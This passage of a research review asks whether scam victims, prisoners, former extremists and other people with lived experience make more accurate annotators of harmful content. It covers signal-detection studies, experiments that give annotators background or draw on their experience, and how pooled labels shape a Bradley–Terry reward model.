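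*Evidence for Anger Saliency during the Recognition of Chimeric Facial Expressions* tested more directly for a general tendency to see anger, in young survivors of Ebola. The researchers showed participants faces that each combined two expressions. With one exception, the survivors chose "anger" more often than other young people only when part of the face was angry. They seem to have given more weight to a real cue rather than seeing anger everywhere. But a face that is half angry and half sad has no single right answer, so giving more weight to the angry half isn't necessarily more accurate. The survivors were no better than the others at recognizing emotions in general, and their trauma came from an epidemic, not abuse.

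Not all maltreatment seems to sharpen perception. In a 2000 study by Pollak and colleagues, neglected children had more trouble telling expressions apart than physically abused children or children with no history of maltreatment, and they tended to mistake other negative expressions for sadness. Neglected children may get less practice because the adults around them show fewer expressions. That would fit the earlier prediction that practice matters more than how badly someone suffered.

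### From faces and voices to written posts

Little of the specific skill in these experiments could help someone label text. A written post has no smile, posture or tone of voice. Its cues are words, names, symbols and what the writer leaves unsaid, and someone quick to notice a tightening jaw may not know what a hostile abbreviation means. The history quiz is closest to the annotator's task because its items were written statements, and it also showed the clearest advantage for insiders, at least in its original setting. But the students could not look up the facts it tested, and an annotator with a browser can.

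Speed also matters less in labeling, because an annotator can reread a finished post, whereas a child who recognizes anger half a second sooner may have time to leave the room. The recorded scene is more relevant to conversations that turn harmful gradually, such as a long exchange in which one person wears down another's refusals. A developer might ask annotators to mark the message where the exchange becomes coercive, but would then face the same problem as the psychologists, because an early mark can come from insight or from general suspicion.

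Expectations probably affect how people judge text at least as much as they affect judgments in the laboratory. A short message from a stranger offers less evidence than a face does, so the reader has to infer the tone. Someone who has learned to expect anger may read "we need to talk" as menacing, where another reader may see a request for a meeting. Developers can check for this by giving annotators similar messages whose senders are known to have meant no harm and counting how often each group flags them.

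## Fraud, deception and extremism: victims and former participants as judges

Fraud comes closer than most harms to having correct labels that don't depend on anyone's values. For example, a text message offering a loan comes either from a lender or from a scammer who plans to take a processing fee without lending anything. Researchers can therefore mix scams with genuine messages, count hits and false alarms, and compare people who have lost money to fraud with people who haven't.

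Building the key still takes some judgment. Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, collected hundreds of messages from Kenyan Twitter users and from members of the country's largest Facebook group for detecting fraud. Two research assistants sorted 516 of them. The team then drew its test items from the messages on which the assistants had disagreed or felt unsure, after discussing them and consulting experts where necessary. So for the hardest messages, the "right" answer is an educated guess. Researchers can avoid this by writing the emails themselves, as in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), a set of invented company emails, though invented scams may differ from real ones. (Phishing is the use of fake messages to get people to click a link or hand over information such as a password.)

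### Do past victims spot more scams?

Kubilay and colleagues showed 1,000 Kenyans 12 text messages, eight of them scams, in two blocks of six. In the first block, participants caught 74% of the scams and correctly accepted 66% of the genuine messages. More than half of the participants said they had been scammed before.

Past victims scored almost exactly the same as everyone else. After the researchers controlled for education, gender, use of financial services and several other traits, the gap in the share of correct answers rounded to zero, with a margin of error of two or three percentage points. People who used many different digital financial services scored about three points higher, perhaps because they had seen more genuine messages from banks and phone companies.

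This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that losing money to a scam makes people much better at recognizing scams in general. It is weaker evidence on whether victims are more suspicious, because the researchers report only victims' total scores. A more suspicious person scores higher on scams but lower on genuine messages, and these differences partly cancel out in the total.

Both groups in the comparison also had a lot of experience with scams. Scammers had contacted 96% of the participants, so nearly all the "non-victims" had been targets too. Someone who has turned away many scams may have had better practice at recognizing them than someone who fell for one.

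An earlier study, *Can adults discriminate between fraudulent and legitimate e-mails?* (Lee, Judges and colleagues, 2021), found that fraud victims were slightly worse at telling the two apart, though the relationship depended on their age and how much fraud they had experienced. The participants were 100 younger and 96 older adults. Both age groups labeled 72% of the emails correctly, but the older adults mislabeled more of the legitimate ones. They must therefore have caught more of the fraudulent ones, so they seem to have been about as skilled as the younger adults but more willing to call an email fraudulent.

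Neither study shows how being defrauded affects a person's ability to spot scams, because people who are bad at spotting them are more likely to become victims. If victims start out below average and learn something from their loss, they could end up level with everyone else, which is what Kubilay and colleagues found. Researchers would have to test the same people before and after a fraud to detect that learning. The cause matters less to a developer choosing annotators, who needs to know how well victims label now.

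Some people counted as non-victims are probably victims. According to the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education charity, up to 70% of known victims of certain frauds don't report the fraud when surveyed. Including them in the comparison group makes any real difference between victims and non-victims look smaller.

In *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults*, victims rated themselves as less vulnerable to scams after the fraud than before it. But they rated their earlier selves from memory, knowing they had been defrauded, and their ratings don't show whether they had actually become harder to fool. *An examination of the effect of recent phishing encounters on phishing susceptibility*, a survey of college students, found that a recent encounter affected people's sense of their own susceptibility in different ways, depending partly on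 how well they had spotted phishing in the past. Like the first study, it measured what people believed about themselves.

### How warnings affect judgment

Losing money to a scam is, among other things, a forceful warning. Experiments with milder warnings can show how a warning affects someone's judgment if researchers measure sensitivity and threshold separately. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016) did so in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* and found that decisions about phishing depend on both, as well as on people's confidence and how bad they think the consequences would be.

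Between the two blocks of messages, Kubilay and colleagues gave half of their participants the kind of advice that banks and phone companies publish, such as watching for spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for a PIN. The table shows the results for participants who weren't paid for correct answers. Sensitivity (d′) is calculated from the group averages.

| | Scams caught | Genuine messages flagged | d′ |
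|---|---|---|---|
| No tips | 69% | 29% | 1.05 |
| Tips | 77% | 38% | 1.04 |

The tips made people more suspicious and more confident, but no better at telling scams from genuine messages. Paying participants for correct answers made little difference, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

If losing money made people about as suspicious as the tips did, victims would have scored only about two points higher on a block of four scams and two genuine messages. That is close to the smallest difference the study could have detected, so victims may well have a lower threshold for suspecting a scam, even though the total scores don't show it.

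Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026), in *Spot the Scam*, found much the same with American students and older adults. Their 214 participants judged 24 emails, half of them scams, and then another 24. In between, one group read a list of warning signs, another read the list and practiced finding the signs in three scam emails, and the rest got no advice. Neither kind of training made people better at telling scams from genuine emails, but both made them more inclined to call an email a scam.

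The warning signs are part of the problem, because honest companies also send urgent emails with links. In the *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* data, each additional sign of phishing multiplied people's odds of correctly classifying a phishing email by about 1.46, but their odds for a legitimate email by 0.68. In Kenya, the messages that people misjudged because of the tips were genuine ones that contained one of the listed signs. A fraud victim who has learned to treat "urgent" as a sign of fraud would make the same mistake.

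Extra suspicion can still be useful. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, estimate that changing people's threshold for treating an email as phishing brings more net benefit than improving their ability to tell phishing from legitimate email. This makes sense for a company protecting its employees' inboxes, because one missed attack may do far more harm than many false alarms. But a developer who wants more suspicious labels can ask labelers for them.

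### Why repeat victimization is weak evidence about skill

Some people lose money to one scam after another. Whether they do depends on much more than their ability to recognize fraud, so repeated losses alone don't show that victims learn nothing or that being defrauded makes people worse at recognizing fraud.

Scammers seek out people who have already paid. *Why Scammers Target Victims of Previous Fraud for Their Next Score*, a page from the American bank Synovus, describes a woman who sent money to a man posing as a celebrity, immediately realized it was a scam, and wrote about it online. Someone claiming to be the real celebrity then messaged her to say he felt terrible about her ordeal. Her first experience didn't protect her. She came to believe that they were in love and emptied her bank account for him.

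Past victims can be much more likely to lose money to scams than other people, even if they are just as good at spotting them, because they are targeted more often. Suppose everyone falls for 2% of the scams they receive, but past victims receive 50 a year and other people receive ten. The chance of losing money at least once a year is then 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 64%, for a past victim and 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 18%, for anyone else.

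The FINRA Foundation's *Does One Size Fit All?* (2022) avoids part of this problem by examining how people responded to a particular scam. Those who had lost money in earlier scams were more likely than others to respond to scams that promised some opportunity, but so were lonely people, and someone who is lonely before the first scam is probably still lonely during the second. Older victims may also differ from other people in memory or attention, which is why *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* compared 51 victims with 100 non-victims on cognitive ability and personality. Such differences may put people at risk both times, even if the first fraud has no effect on the second.

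Responding to a scam also doesn't prove that someone failed to recognize it. Of the 719 people in the FINRA Foundation's survey who responded to a scam, 307 lost money. Some of the others may have been suspicious all along and replied to find out more. Canfield found that people perform differently when evaluating a message than when deciding what to do about it. Annotators only evaluate, with nobody rushing them and nothing to gain if the offer is real. A person who has twice sent money to a supposed fiancé might therefore label other people's romance scams well.

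Some repeat victims can't learn from being defrauded because they don't accept that it happened. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, a review of research on fraud, notes that some victims refuse to believe that a crime took place even after the police, their bank and their family have shown them the evidence.

### How experts and ordinary people notice phishing

Wash (2020), in *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had caught in their own inboxes. The experts read their email normally, without first checking each message against a list of warning signs, until something about a message, usually a link and a request to act, made them consider that it might be phishing. Only then did they look for technical details that could settle the question, and once they found some, they deleted or reported the email.

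Jisc's *How to become an expert phish-spotter* (2020), from a British organization that provides technology to universities, describes these experts as sensitive to the unusual. This requires knowing what is usual, and university IT staff know which systems their employer runs and what its real notices look like. They would lose much of that advantage if they labeled a foreign hospital's email, as would fraud victims who have learned how their own bank writes to them. The interviews covered only successes, so they can't show how often the experts missed a phishing email or whether the experts would do better than other people in a test.

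Ordinary people also rely on what they know about their own lives. Junger, Koning and colleagues (*In their own words*, 2023) asked people in the Netherlands about failed fraud attempts. Of the 934 who gave usable answers, 28% had noticed a mistake, such as a reference to children they didn't have or a bank they didn't use. Another 7% had relied on private knowledge, such as knowing that their father would never write like that. None of this would help them label a message sent to somebody else.

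Of the 934 people, 15 (1.6%) said that an earlier bad experience had saved them, while 69% credited their knowledge of fraud. Similarly, in the FINRA Foundation's survey, people who had heard of a particular scam were less likely to respond to it. Hearing about a scam may protect people better than having fallen for a different one.

The Dutch figures exaggerate the contrast, though. The researchers didn't ask participants directly whether experience had helped, and some of those who recognized a trick may have known it from an earlier loss they didn't mention. The researchers also counted answers such as "clearly phishing" as knowledge of fraud, although such answers don't explain how the person knew.

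In *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, Wash, Nthala and Rader collected 297 Americans' accounts of a phishing email. They found that these users spotted phishing in much the same way as the experts did, and also had knowledge that the experts lacked. If that knowledge is about their own contacts and accounts, they are the best judges of their own inboxes, but a developer has little reason to prefer them for labeling other people's email.

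#### When AI writes the scam

Some of the cues that people learned from older scams are disappearing. A language model doesn't make the spelling mistakes that banks have told their customers to look for, and it can fit a message to its target. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested phishing emails that a language model wrote using people's public social media posts. Participants, who didn't know the study was about AI, rated how suspicious emails seemed. Those shown real phishing emails from an existing collection rated them 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless emails, while those shown the AI-written emails rated them 0.36 points less suspicious.

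If phishing emails look more innocent than honest ones, an annotator who becomes more suspicious will tend to add more false alarms than hits. The size of this difference in appearance depends on which honest emails the researchers chose, and a set of very bland ones might have reversed it. But the result suggests that experience of older scams may help little with these emails, and might even mislead people who take good spelling and personal details as signs of honesty.

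A victim of an AI-written scam would have seen a recent example, but it is less clear what they could learn from it, because a message built around one person's holiday photographs and job title may share few surface features with the next. The surest sign of fraud may be outside the text, such as whether the supposed sender really wrote it. If so, an annotator who can look up the sender's address or call the company would have a larger advantage than one who has lost money to a scam. Junger and colleagues cite research in which people recalled lies they had been told. They had detected only 15% of the lies at the time, and mostly learned the truth later from other people or physical evidence.

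### Prisoners judging lies

Victims have been deceived, while offenders have often both deceived others and been deceived themselves. In a 1996 study of beliefs about the signs of lying, Aldert Vrij and Gün Semin found that prisoners had a more accurate idea of how liars behave than customs or police officers did. According to Temple Law School, the researchers thought this was because prisoners encounter a lot of deception, have strong reasons to detect it, and find out whether their suspicions were right. Prisoners in this line of research were less likely to hold the common belief that liars fidget and shift about.

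A later Swedish survey of 107 prisoners, 103 prison staff and 116 students found a similar pattern. *Imprisoned knowledge* (Granhag, Andersson and colleagues, 2004) reports that the prisoners held fewer stereotyped beliefs about lying than the staff or students did. The thesis *Deception detection*, which covers the same survey, also credits feedback. Prison staff presumably hear plenty of lies at work too, so if this explanation is right, the prisoners' advantage comes from learning afterwards which statements were false, not just from hearing lies.

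In contrast to some other studies, *Lie-Detection Biases among Male Police Interrogators, Prisoners, and Laypersons* found that prisoners shared the usual misconceptions about how liars behave, although they did know that lying is related to dilated pupils. The study compared about 30 men from each group. The prisoners rated their own ability to detect lies no higher than laypeople rated theirs.

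*Suspicious minds* (Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues, 2004) tested how accurately prisoners detect lies, since having better beliefs about lying doesn't guarantee better judgments. In the study, 52 prisoners and 52 students watched videotaped statements by witnesses who were either lying or telling the truth about an event. The prisoners were better than the students at identifying the lies, but no better at identifying the truthful statements. They also had a strong tendency to answer "lie".

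That tendency alone could explain the prisoners' advantage on lies. Junger and colleagues summarize a review of 206 earlier experiments, in which people correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. This corresponds to a d′ of only 0.20 and a bias toward believing what people say.

| Judge | Lies identified | Truths identified | Average of the two | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person in earlier experiments | 47% | 61% | 54% | 0.20 |
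| Imaginary judge with the opposite lean | 61% | 47% | 54% | 0.20 |

The imaginary judge beats the typical person by 14 points on lies without being any better at telling lies from truths.

The prisoners' overall accuracy was above chance, while the students' wasn't, which suggests that the prisoners had some real skill. If lies and truths are equally common, a judge who merely answers "lie" more often gains as much accuracy on lies as they lose on truths, and so stays at 50%. The prisoners must therefore have detected some difference between lies and truths. But the students may have only narrowly missed significance, and one group passing a statistical test that the other fails doesn't show that the groups differ. At most, the experiment supports that prisoners have a lower threshold for calling a statement a lie and may also be better at telling lies from truths.

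Being a prisoner is also only a proxy for experience with deception, since the 52 prisoners may have included both people who lied for a living and people convicted of drunk driving. The study didn't single out people convicted of fraud, who would be the most relevant group for labeling scams. Participants judged people speaking on video, whereas annotators mostly work with text.

Practice at the specific task may matter more. In *Detecting true lies* (2004), police officers who reported more experience interviewing suspects were better at judging whether suspects were lying. Officers who relied on popular cues such as fidgeting and averted eyes were less accurate, and officers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

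### Former extremists

Former extremists, or formers, have an advantage over prisoners because they know a particular coded language and don't have to rely only on a general feel for dishonesty. But a former who flags more posts than other annotators may have recognized more codes or may just be more suspicious, and the same uncertainty applies to the prisoners' success at detecting lies.

Frey and colleagues had no independent record to check the former gang members' readings of tweets against. Researchers face the same problem whenever they ask former participants to explain propaganda or pick out dangerous users. Unless someone checks the answers against an outcome, researchers learn only what the former participants believe.

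A former member's knowledge of slang dates quickly, but a movement's founding texts and oldest symbols change slowly, and someone who left twenty years ago would probably still recognize them. A developer who hires a former member should therefore ask when the person left and which parts of the movement they knew. The developer might do better with a series of people who left recently than with one permanent adviser.

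Another worry is how formers are selected. Programs that try to draw people out of extremism often employ them because a recruit may listen to someone who has been in the same position. That makes sense for choosing a mentor, but it has little to do with how accurately the person reads posts. Formers who work in public are also a small and unusual group, since they are willing to talk about their experience and audiences want to hear them. Someone with a dramatic story and a senior rank will get more invitations than someone who spent four years quietly moderating a forum, although the moderator may know far more about how members write. A former whose income depends on being an expert also has some incentive to find hidden meanings. This doesn't imply that formers are dishonest, but a developer should test them like anyone else.

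#### A test of formers as annotators

Such a test would need an answer key that didn't come from former members. Researchers could take coded posts from leaked chat logs in which members explain the terms to newcomers, or from trials in which evidence showed what the writer meant. They would mix these with posts that use the same numbers, pictures and phrases innocently, such as sports scores, birth years and jokes by people with no connection to the movement.

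The researchers would then compare recent formers, people who left long ago, scholars who study the movement, and ordinary annotators. If the scholars did as well as the recent formers, a developer could hire either. The posts should come from several years, so the researchers could calculate d′ for each period and see how fast formers' knowledge fades after they leave. The groups could also judge, in a separate set of items, which users went on to commit violence, a task on which the theories of expertise predict that formers will have little or no advantage.

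Each person would have to label many posts. An annotator who catches 80% of coded posts and flags 20% of innocent ones has a d′ of 1.68. After 100 posts of each kind, the margin of error on that figure is about 0.4 either way, so two such annotators' scores would have to differ by nearly 0.6 before chance became an unlikely explanation. With ten posts of each kind, the difference would have to be about 1.8, which is larger than the annotator's whole score. The study would also need several dozen formers. Finding that many who left recently and are willing to read the material again may be the hardest part, and researchers could reasonably ask first whether the work is good for them.

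## Experiments that give annotators context or prompt them to draw on experience

If people with direct experience label harm more accurately than others, it may be because they know certain facts, such as what a nickname or a number means, which a developer could write down and give to every annotator. Or their lives may have given them a perspective on what they read that no glossary can supply and that an ordinary labeling form may fail to bring out. The philosopher Lidal Dror's view supports the first explanation for most kinds of knowledge, while Cercas Curry and colleagues favor the second. Some researchers have tested the first idea by explaining content to annotators who lack the background. Others have tested the second by asking annotators to think about their own lives before or while they label.

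### Explaining unfamiliar terms

An annotator who doesn't realize which group a post is about can hardly judge whether it attacks that group. *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs* (Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani, 2022) gives an example in which none of ten annotators recognized that a post was about LGBT+ people, a mistake that more sympathy for LGBT+ people wouldn't have prevented.

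In *Enhancing Hate Speech Annotations with Background Semantics* (2024), Paula Reyero Lobo of the Knowledge Media Institute and three colleagues added background to posts to explain hate speech terms that general annotators were unlikely to know. They measured how much annotators from the targeted group agreed with annotators from outside it, with and without the background. The background raised agreement by up to 11.3% on average and brought the outsiders' labels closer to the insiders'.

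This is to be expected if insiders' labels depend on facts, because an outsider who reads the explanation then knows those facts too. A developer might need insiders only to write the explanations, and could hire anyone to do the labeling. The example of the social work students who learned from former gang members' readings of tweets also supports this. Insiders would still have to notice which terms need explaining, and keep the explanations up to date as slang changes.

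The experiment is weaker evidence about accuracy. As in ModelCitizens, the researchers assumed that insiders were the better judges, so the results couldn't have shown insiders to be wrong. An explanation can also act as a hint. An annotator told that a word is a slur may label a post hateful even when its writer quoted the word to object to it. Outsiders who took such hints would agree more with insiders who already flagged those posts, without getting any better at telling hateful posts from harmless ones. And where insiders disagree, as Chance and colleagues found with reclaimed slurs, outsiders have no single insider reading to learn.

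### Outsiders judging Korean comments

Background can also lead people to see less harm, which is harder to explain as a hint. In *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), a German and an Indonesian graduate student judged whether 16 Korean comments, translated into English, were offensive. Each student's answers matched those of native Korean annotators on nine comments.

Sometimes the students knew they were missing context. When a comment mentioned the Northwest Youth League, a violent anticommunist group of the 1940s, both students answered "I don't know" and asked for information about it. At other times they didn't realize they were missing anything. They marked a comment about rooting out "pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive because "root out" sounded violent. In Korea, "pro-Japanese collaborators" refers to people who cooperated with Japanese colonial rule and whom Koreans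 widely condemn. Knowing this would have kept the students from mislabeling the comment, which the native annotators didn't find offensive.

Park and colleagues then had three non-Koreans judge 12 comments, first without help and then with notes on the cultural background. The language model GPT-4o wrote the notes from web searches, with instructions to stick to objective context. Accuracy rose from 22% (8 of 36 answers) to 61% (22 of 36).

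The improvement is weaker evidence for the notes' usefulness than it looks. Seven of the 12 comments were offensive, so answering "offensive" every time would have scored 58%. Accuracy started far below what guessing would give, presumably because "I don't know" counted as wrong, so the notes may have done little more than make people willing to answer. People were also seeing the comments for the second time. GPT-4o's own labels are somewhat better evidence that the notes contained useful facts, since its accuracy on the same comments rose from 67% to 92%.

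Even with notes, outsiders averaged 73% on another 28 comments, while Korean annotators averaged 89% across the whole dataset. The 28 comments were hard ones on which AI moderators had disagreed. The answer key was also the majority vote of the three Koreans who had labeled each comment, so at least two of the three were right by definition and the Koreans' average couldn't have fallen below 67%. The gap may therefore overstate any remaining advantage of having grown up in Korea.

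### What a definition leaves open

*Hateful Word in Context Classification* (Hoeken, Zarrieß and Alaçam, 2024) gave annotators dictionary definitions of the words they were judging, and found that a word's hatefulness in a sentence didn't always follow from its definition. When the researchers trained programs to predict the labels, definitions helped overall, but not for words whose hateful connotations vary. For those words, information about the annotator became more important. It therefore seems that giving annotators facts works for some of the material, and that people differ on the rest for other reasons.

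Giving annotators a definition of hate speech itself helps even less. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed such a definition to one of two groups of internet users before they rated messages. That group's opinions moved partway toward the definition, but its ratings were no more reliable. The definition gave them the researchers' criteria for hate speech but no help interpreting particular messages.

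### Uncertain annotators and divided ones

It is hard to tell from a single label whether an annotator lacks information or holds a different view. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) therefore asked annotators to mark a range of acceptable ratings for each comment. A wide range means that the annotator is unsure, and ranges in different places on the scale mean that annotators disagree.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges. The disagreement score depends on how much of one person's range lies inside another's, compared with what chance would give. Suppose Ana accepts ratings from 0.2 to 0.4 and Ben accepts 0.3 to 0.5. Half (0.5) of Ana's range lies inside Ben's. A randomly placed range as wide as Ben's would cover 0.2 of hers on average, so Ana agrees with Ben by 0.3 more than chance. If Ben instead accepts 0.7 to 0.9, none of Ana's range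 lies inside his, and the figure is −0.2. Ana and Ben are equally sure in both cases because their ranges are the same width.

The researchers tried two remedies on 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The first was to show annotators the comment each one replied to, and the second was to give them guidelines written by people who had discussed disputed comments together. The added context cut ambiguity by 25.7% in the most ambiguous tenth of the comments, and the guidelines cut disagreement by 11.2% in the most disputed tenth. Each tenth is only five comments, and comments picked for extreme scores tend to score less extremely the next time anyway, so both figures probably overstate how well the remedies work.

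Adding context to every comment raised disagreement slightly, by 3.54%. Two annotators who have no strong opinion about a puzzling comment may form opposite opinions once they see what it was replying to.

The ambiguity score would also fail to detect some of the most important gaps in knowledge. The students who misread the comment about collaborators had no reason to give a wide range, because they didn't know they lacked background knowledge. A developer who sent background notes only to annotators who felt unsure would not have corrected their mistake.

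### Drawing out annotators' own experience

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, start from the idea that people may have relevant experience without thinking of it while they label. A form that records someone as an immigrant doesn't make them draw on having immigrated. Their procedure, called AXLE, tries to bring the experience to mind first:

1. The annotator reads a vignette, a short description of a public dispute. Depending on the topic, it concerns a meeting about housing for undocumented migrants, a boycott of a bakery that celebrated a minority's religious holiday, or a professor's article against identity politics.
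2. A language model asks how the annotator's own life relates to the dispute, one question at a time, for up to five turns. It steers toward seven aspects of life, including upbringing, class, race and disability, without naming them. If an answer is very short, it asks for a specific memory.
3. The model turns the answers into a first-person narrative, 174 words long on average. The annotator reviews it and can reopen it at any time while labeling.
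4. The annotator rates ten posts from 1 ("not harmful") to 5 ("clearly harmful") and explains each rating in at least 50 words.

The experiment had a two-by-two design. The researchers recruited 104 annotators, half with lived experience relevant to the topic and half without. In each half, 30 people went through the whole procedure and 22 skipped the first three steps. Each person labeled the ten posts on one topic, which gave 1,040 labels.

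The researchers wrote the posts to divide readers. Each had to pass as an ordinary opinion, contain no slurs, echo the language of groups that want to exclude others, and plausibly be read differently by someone with direct experience. One example is "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Munir and colleagues accept that the procedure would probably have smaller effects on a more typical set of posts.

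| Average harm rating | Without the conversation | With the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited for relevant experience | 2.88 | 3.16 |
| Recruited for lacking it | 2.68 | 3.08 |
| Everyone | 2.78 | 3.12 |

People recruited for their experience found the posts more relevant to themselves than the others did, but the two groups' harm ratings didn't differ significantly (p = .61). This is surprising because the posts were chosen as ones where experience should matter. With 52 people in each group, the study could have missed a small difference. Opposite ratings among the people with experience could also have cancelled out in the average.

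The recruitment criteria may also explain it, because they recorded group membership, not experience of abuse. For the posts on gender and sexuality, being a woman was enough to count as having lived experience. For those on religion, belonging to a minority faith was enough. Only six of the 12 people who met the religion criterion were Muslim, although several of the posts were about Islam. A Buddhist who had never faced hostility counted as having lived experience for a post about a halal butcher.

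The conversation made a clearer difference than the recruitment. It raised the average harm rating by about a third of a point and changed the reasons people gave. In a sample of 240 explanations from 24 annotators, the share that relied on the annotator's own position rose from 20.8% without the conversation to 50.8% with it. These explanations drew on things such as a personal memory, a group the annotator belonged to or a kind of rhetoric they recognized. Explanations that relied only on the literal wording fell from 40.8% to 12.5%. Agreement, measured by alpha, fell from an already very low .111 to .066.

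#### Experience or suggestion?

Munir and colleagues, who are perspectivists, see the fall in agreement as a success because they think the conversation brought out readings that ordinary labeling doesn't use. Annotators were about as committed to a single reading as before, but they reached it from different starting points.

Another explanation is that participants gave the labels they thought the researchers wanted. They had just told the researchers' chatbot about their background and had the resulting story open beside the posts, so they could have guessed that they were meant to use it, and perhaps that they were meant to find some harm. Munir and colleagues concede that this would explain the higher ratings equally well. But they argue that if participants had all been following the same hint, their labels should have become more alike, and instead the labels became more spread out.

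The reply holds only if everyone responds to the hint equally. If half the participants follow it and the others ignore it, their ratings diverge. Annotators also used the scale differently with the conversation, choosing "clearly harmful" 17.3% of the time, compared with 9.5% without it. Anything that pushed some people toward a rarely used answer would tend to spread the labels more evenly over the five answers, whether or not it related to their lives.

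The results also differed by topic. Ratings of the posts about religion rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread stayed about the same, so annotators generally shifted in the same direction. They had just read about people flooding a bakery with hostile reviews, which could make anyone more alert to religious hostility, even without recalling a personal experience. On gender, the average hardly changed (2.94 and 2.88), but the spread grew because some annotators raised their ratings and others lowered them. That result fits the researchers' interpretation best. On immigration, which had more than half of the participants, agreement rose slightly. The figures for religion and gender come from only 24 people each.

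The explanations are also mixed evidence. Two of the 12 people in the sample who had the conversation ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence. However, excluding their explanations and the few that copied the narrative, about half of the rest still relied on the annotator's own position, so rote answers don't account for the increase. A more serious problem is that five of the 12 narratives a language model wrote about the annotators' lives contained something the conversation didn't support, and the annotators had these narratives beside them as they worked.

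The conversation shrank the gap between insiders and everyone else from 0.20 to 0.08 points. It should have widened the gap if insiders had a perspective that ordinary labeling leaves unused. People recruited for lacking the experience mentioned some aspect of their background in 48.3% of explanations after the conversation, compared with 10.0% without it, and often it wasn't the aspect that the topic called for. Some drew on their class or where they grew up to judge posts about gender. Munir and colleagues take this to mean that everybody has some kind of position that the right prompt can activate. That may be true, but it concerns experience in general rather than direct experience of the harm in the post.

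The experiment also can't show whether anyone's labels became more accurate. The researchers hold that tasks like this have no answer key independent of the annotators, and they included no plainly harmless posts to test for false alarms. But readers of these posts differ partly in what facts they know. One post says of demographic change that "someone is choosing this", which echoes the "great replacement" conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations. Several annotators in the study defended a low harm rating by saying that they weren't familiar with such language, a gap that one line of background could fill. A third group given such notes instead of the conversation would have shown how much facts alone can change ratings. A fourth group that talked with the chatbot about something unrelated would have helped to separate the effect of experience from that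 of suggestion.

### Writing down identity and reasons with each label

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to reflect on their identities while labeling. Thirty crowdworkers first listed their ethnicity, gender and ability and noted how each had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement, highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each passage with parts of their identity, and briefly explained the connection. Five of them also gave interviews. The study had no comparison group and was about fairness, not harm, so it can show what such tags and explanations look like but not whether they improve labels.

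Many workers reasoned from their own experience. Others relied on what Arzberger and colleagues call "imaginative solidarity", such as a man who had never faced discrimination in hiring but said he could easily put himself in the place of someone who had. Some noticed what they were likely to miss. One woman wrote that she tended to overlook the needs of disabled people. An ordinary label would not show these differences, but the notes would let a developer tell a first-hand judgment from a guess about other people, though first-hand judgments are not always more accurate.

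Developers can also use the notes to separate facts from perspectives. One worker had rated the job advertisement "very fair", then realized on reflection that its demand for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who spoke perfect English. Any annotator can use that point once somebody has made it. Two women reacted differently to the beauty advertisement, which promised readers the "flawless fairness" they deserved. One wrote that it made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while the other felt that it called her not pretty enough. Neither had missed a fact that the other could supply, so a developer would want to keep both responses if labels are supposed to record how people react.

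Such notes aren't always reliable. One worker tagged her comment "gender" although her objection was that poorer people couldn't afford the product. Others wrote only a word or two, perhaps because they didn't want to say more. Arzberger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reflection was performative. Listing their identity before rating two texts about gender also gives workers a strong hint about what to look for, much as AXLE's conversation does.

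These methods take time and may be hardest on the people with the most relevant experience. One man found it emotional to remember his childhood, and a woman worried about who would see her data until she was reassured about her privacy. The 30 workers took an average of 32 minutes to label two texts. In AXLE, where several people disclosed discrimination or religious hostility, the steps other than labeling took a median of 18.6 minutes with the conversation and 7.9 minutes without it. An insider can explain a term once in a written note, but these methods require every annotator to revisit their own life.

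## What a reward model learns when few labelers have the experience

A labeler with direct experience may recognize a threat that others miss, but this helps only if the label affects what the reward model learns. A developer who fits one reward model to everyone's judgments may lose most of that information. How much is lost depends on what share of the labels come from people with the experience and on whether the developer records who gave each label.

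### How a developer fits a reward model

A reward model gives each output a number, its reward r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyze in *Distributional Preference Learning*, connects these numbers with people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e<sup>r(A)</sup> / (e<sup>r(A)</sup> + e<sup>r(B)</sup>) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>).

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If the rewards are equal, people choose A half the time, and if A's reward is higher by 1, they choose it 73% of the time.

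To fit the model, the developer pools everyone's choices and looks for the rewards that would have made those choices most probable. If people chose A in a share p of the comparisons, this means minimizing

−p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P),

which is lowest when P equals p. The fitted gap is then log(p / (1 − p)). A real reward model has to score millions of texts with one network and won't match every pair exactly, but training pulls it toward these values. The calculation contains no record of who made each choice.

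In a hypothetical example, ten labelers compare A and B. Nine see nothing wrong with A and prefer it with probability 0.7. The tenth, who has direct experience, sees a threat in A and prefers A with probability 0.1. The pooled preference is (9 × 0.7 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.64, which gives a reward gap of 0.58 in A's favor. The gap would be 0.85 without the tenth labeler and −2.20 with only the tenth.

| Share of labelers with the experience | Pooled preference for A | Fitted reward gap |
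|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 0.46 | −0.16 |
| 100% | 0.10 | −2.20 |

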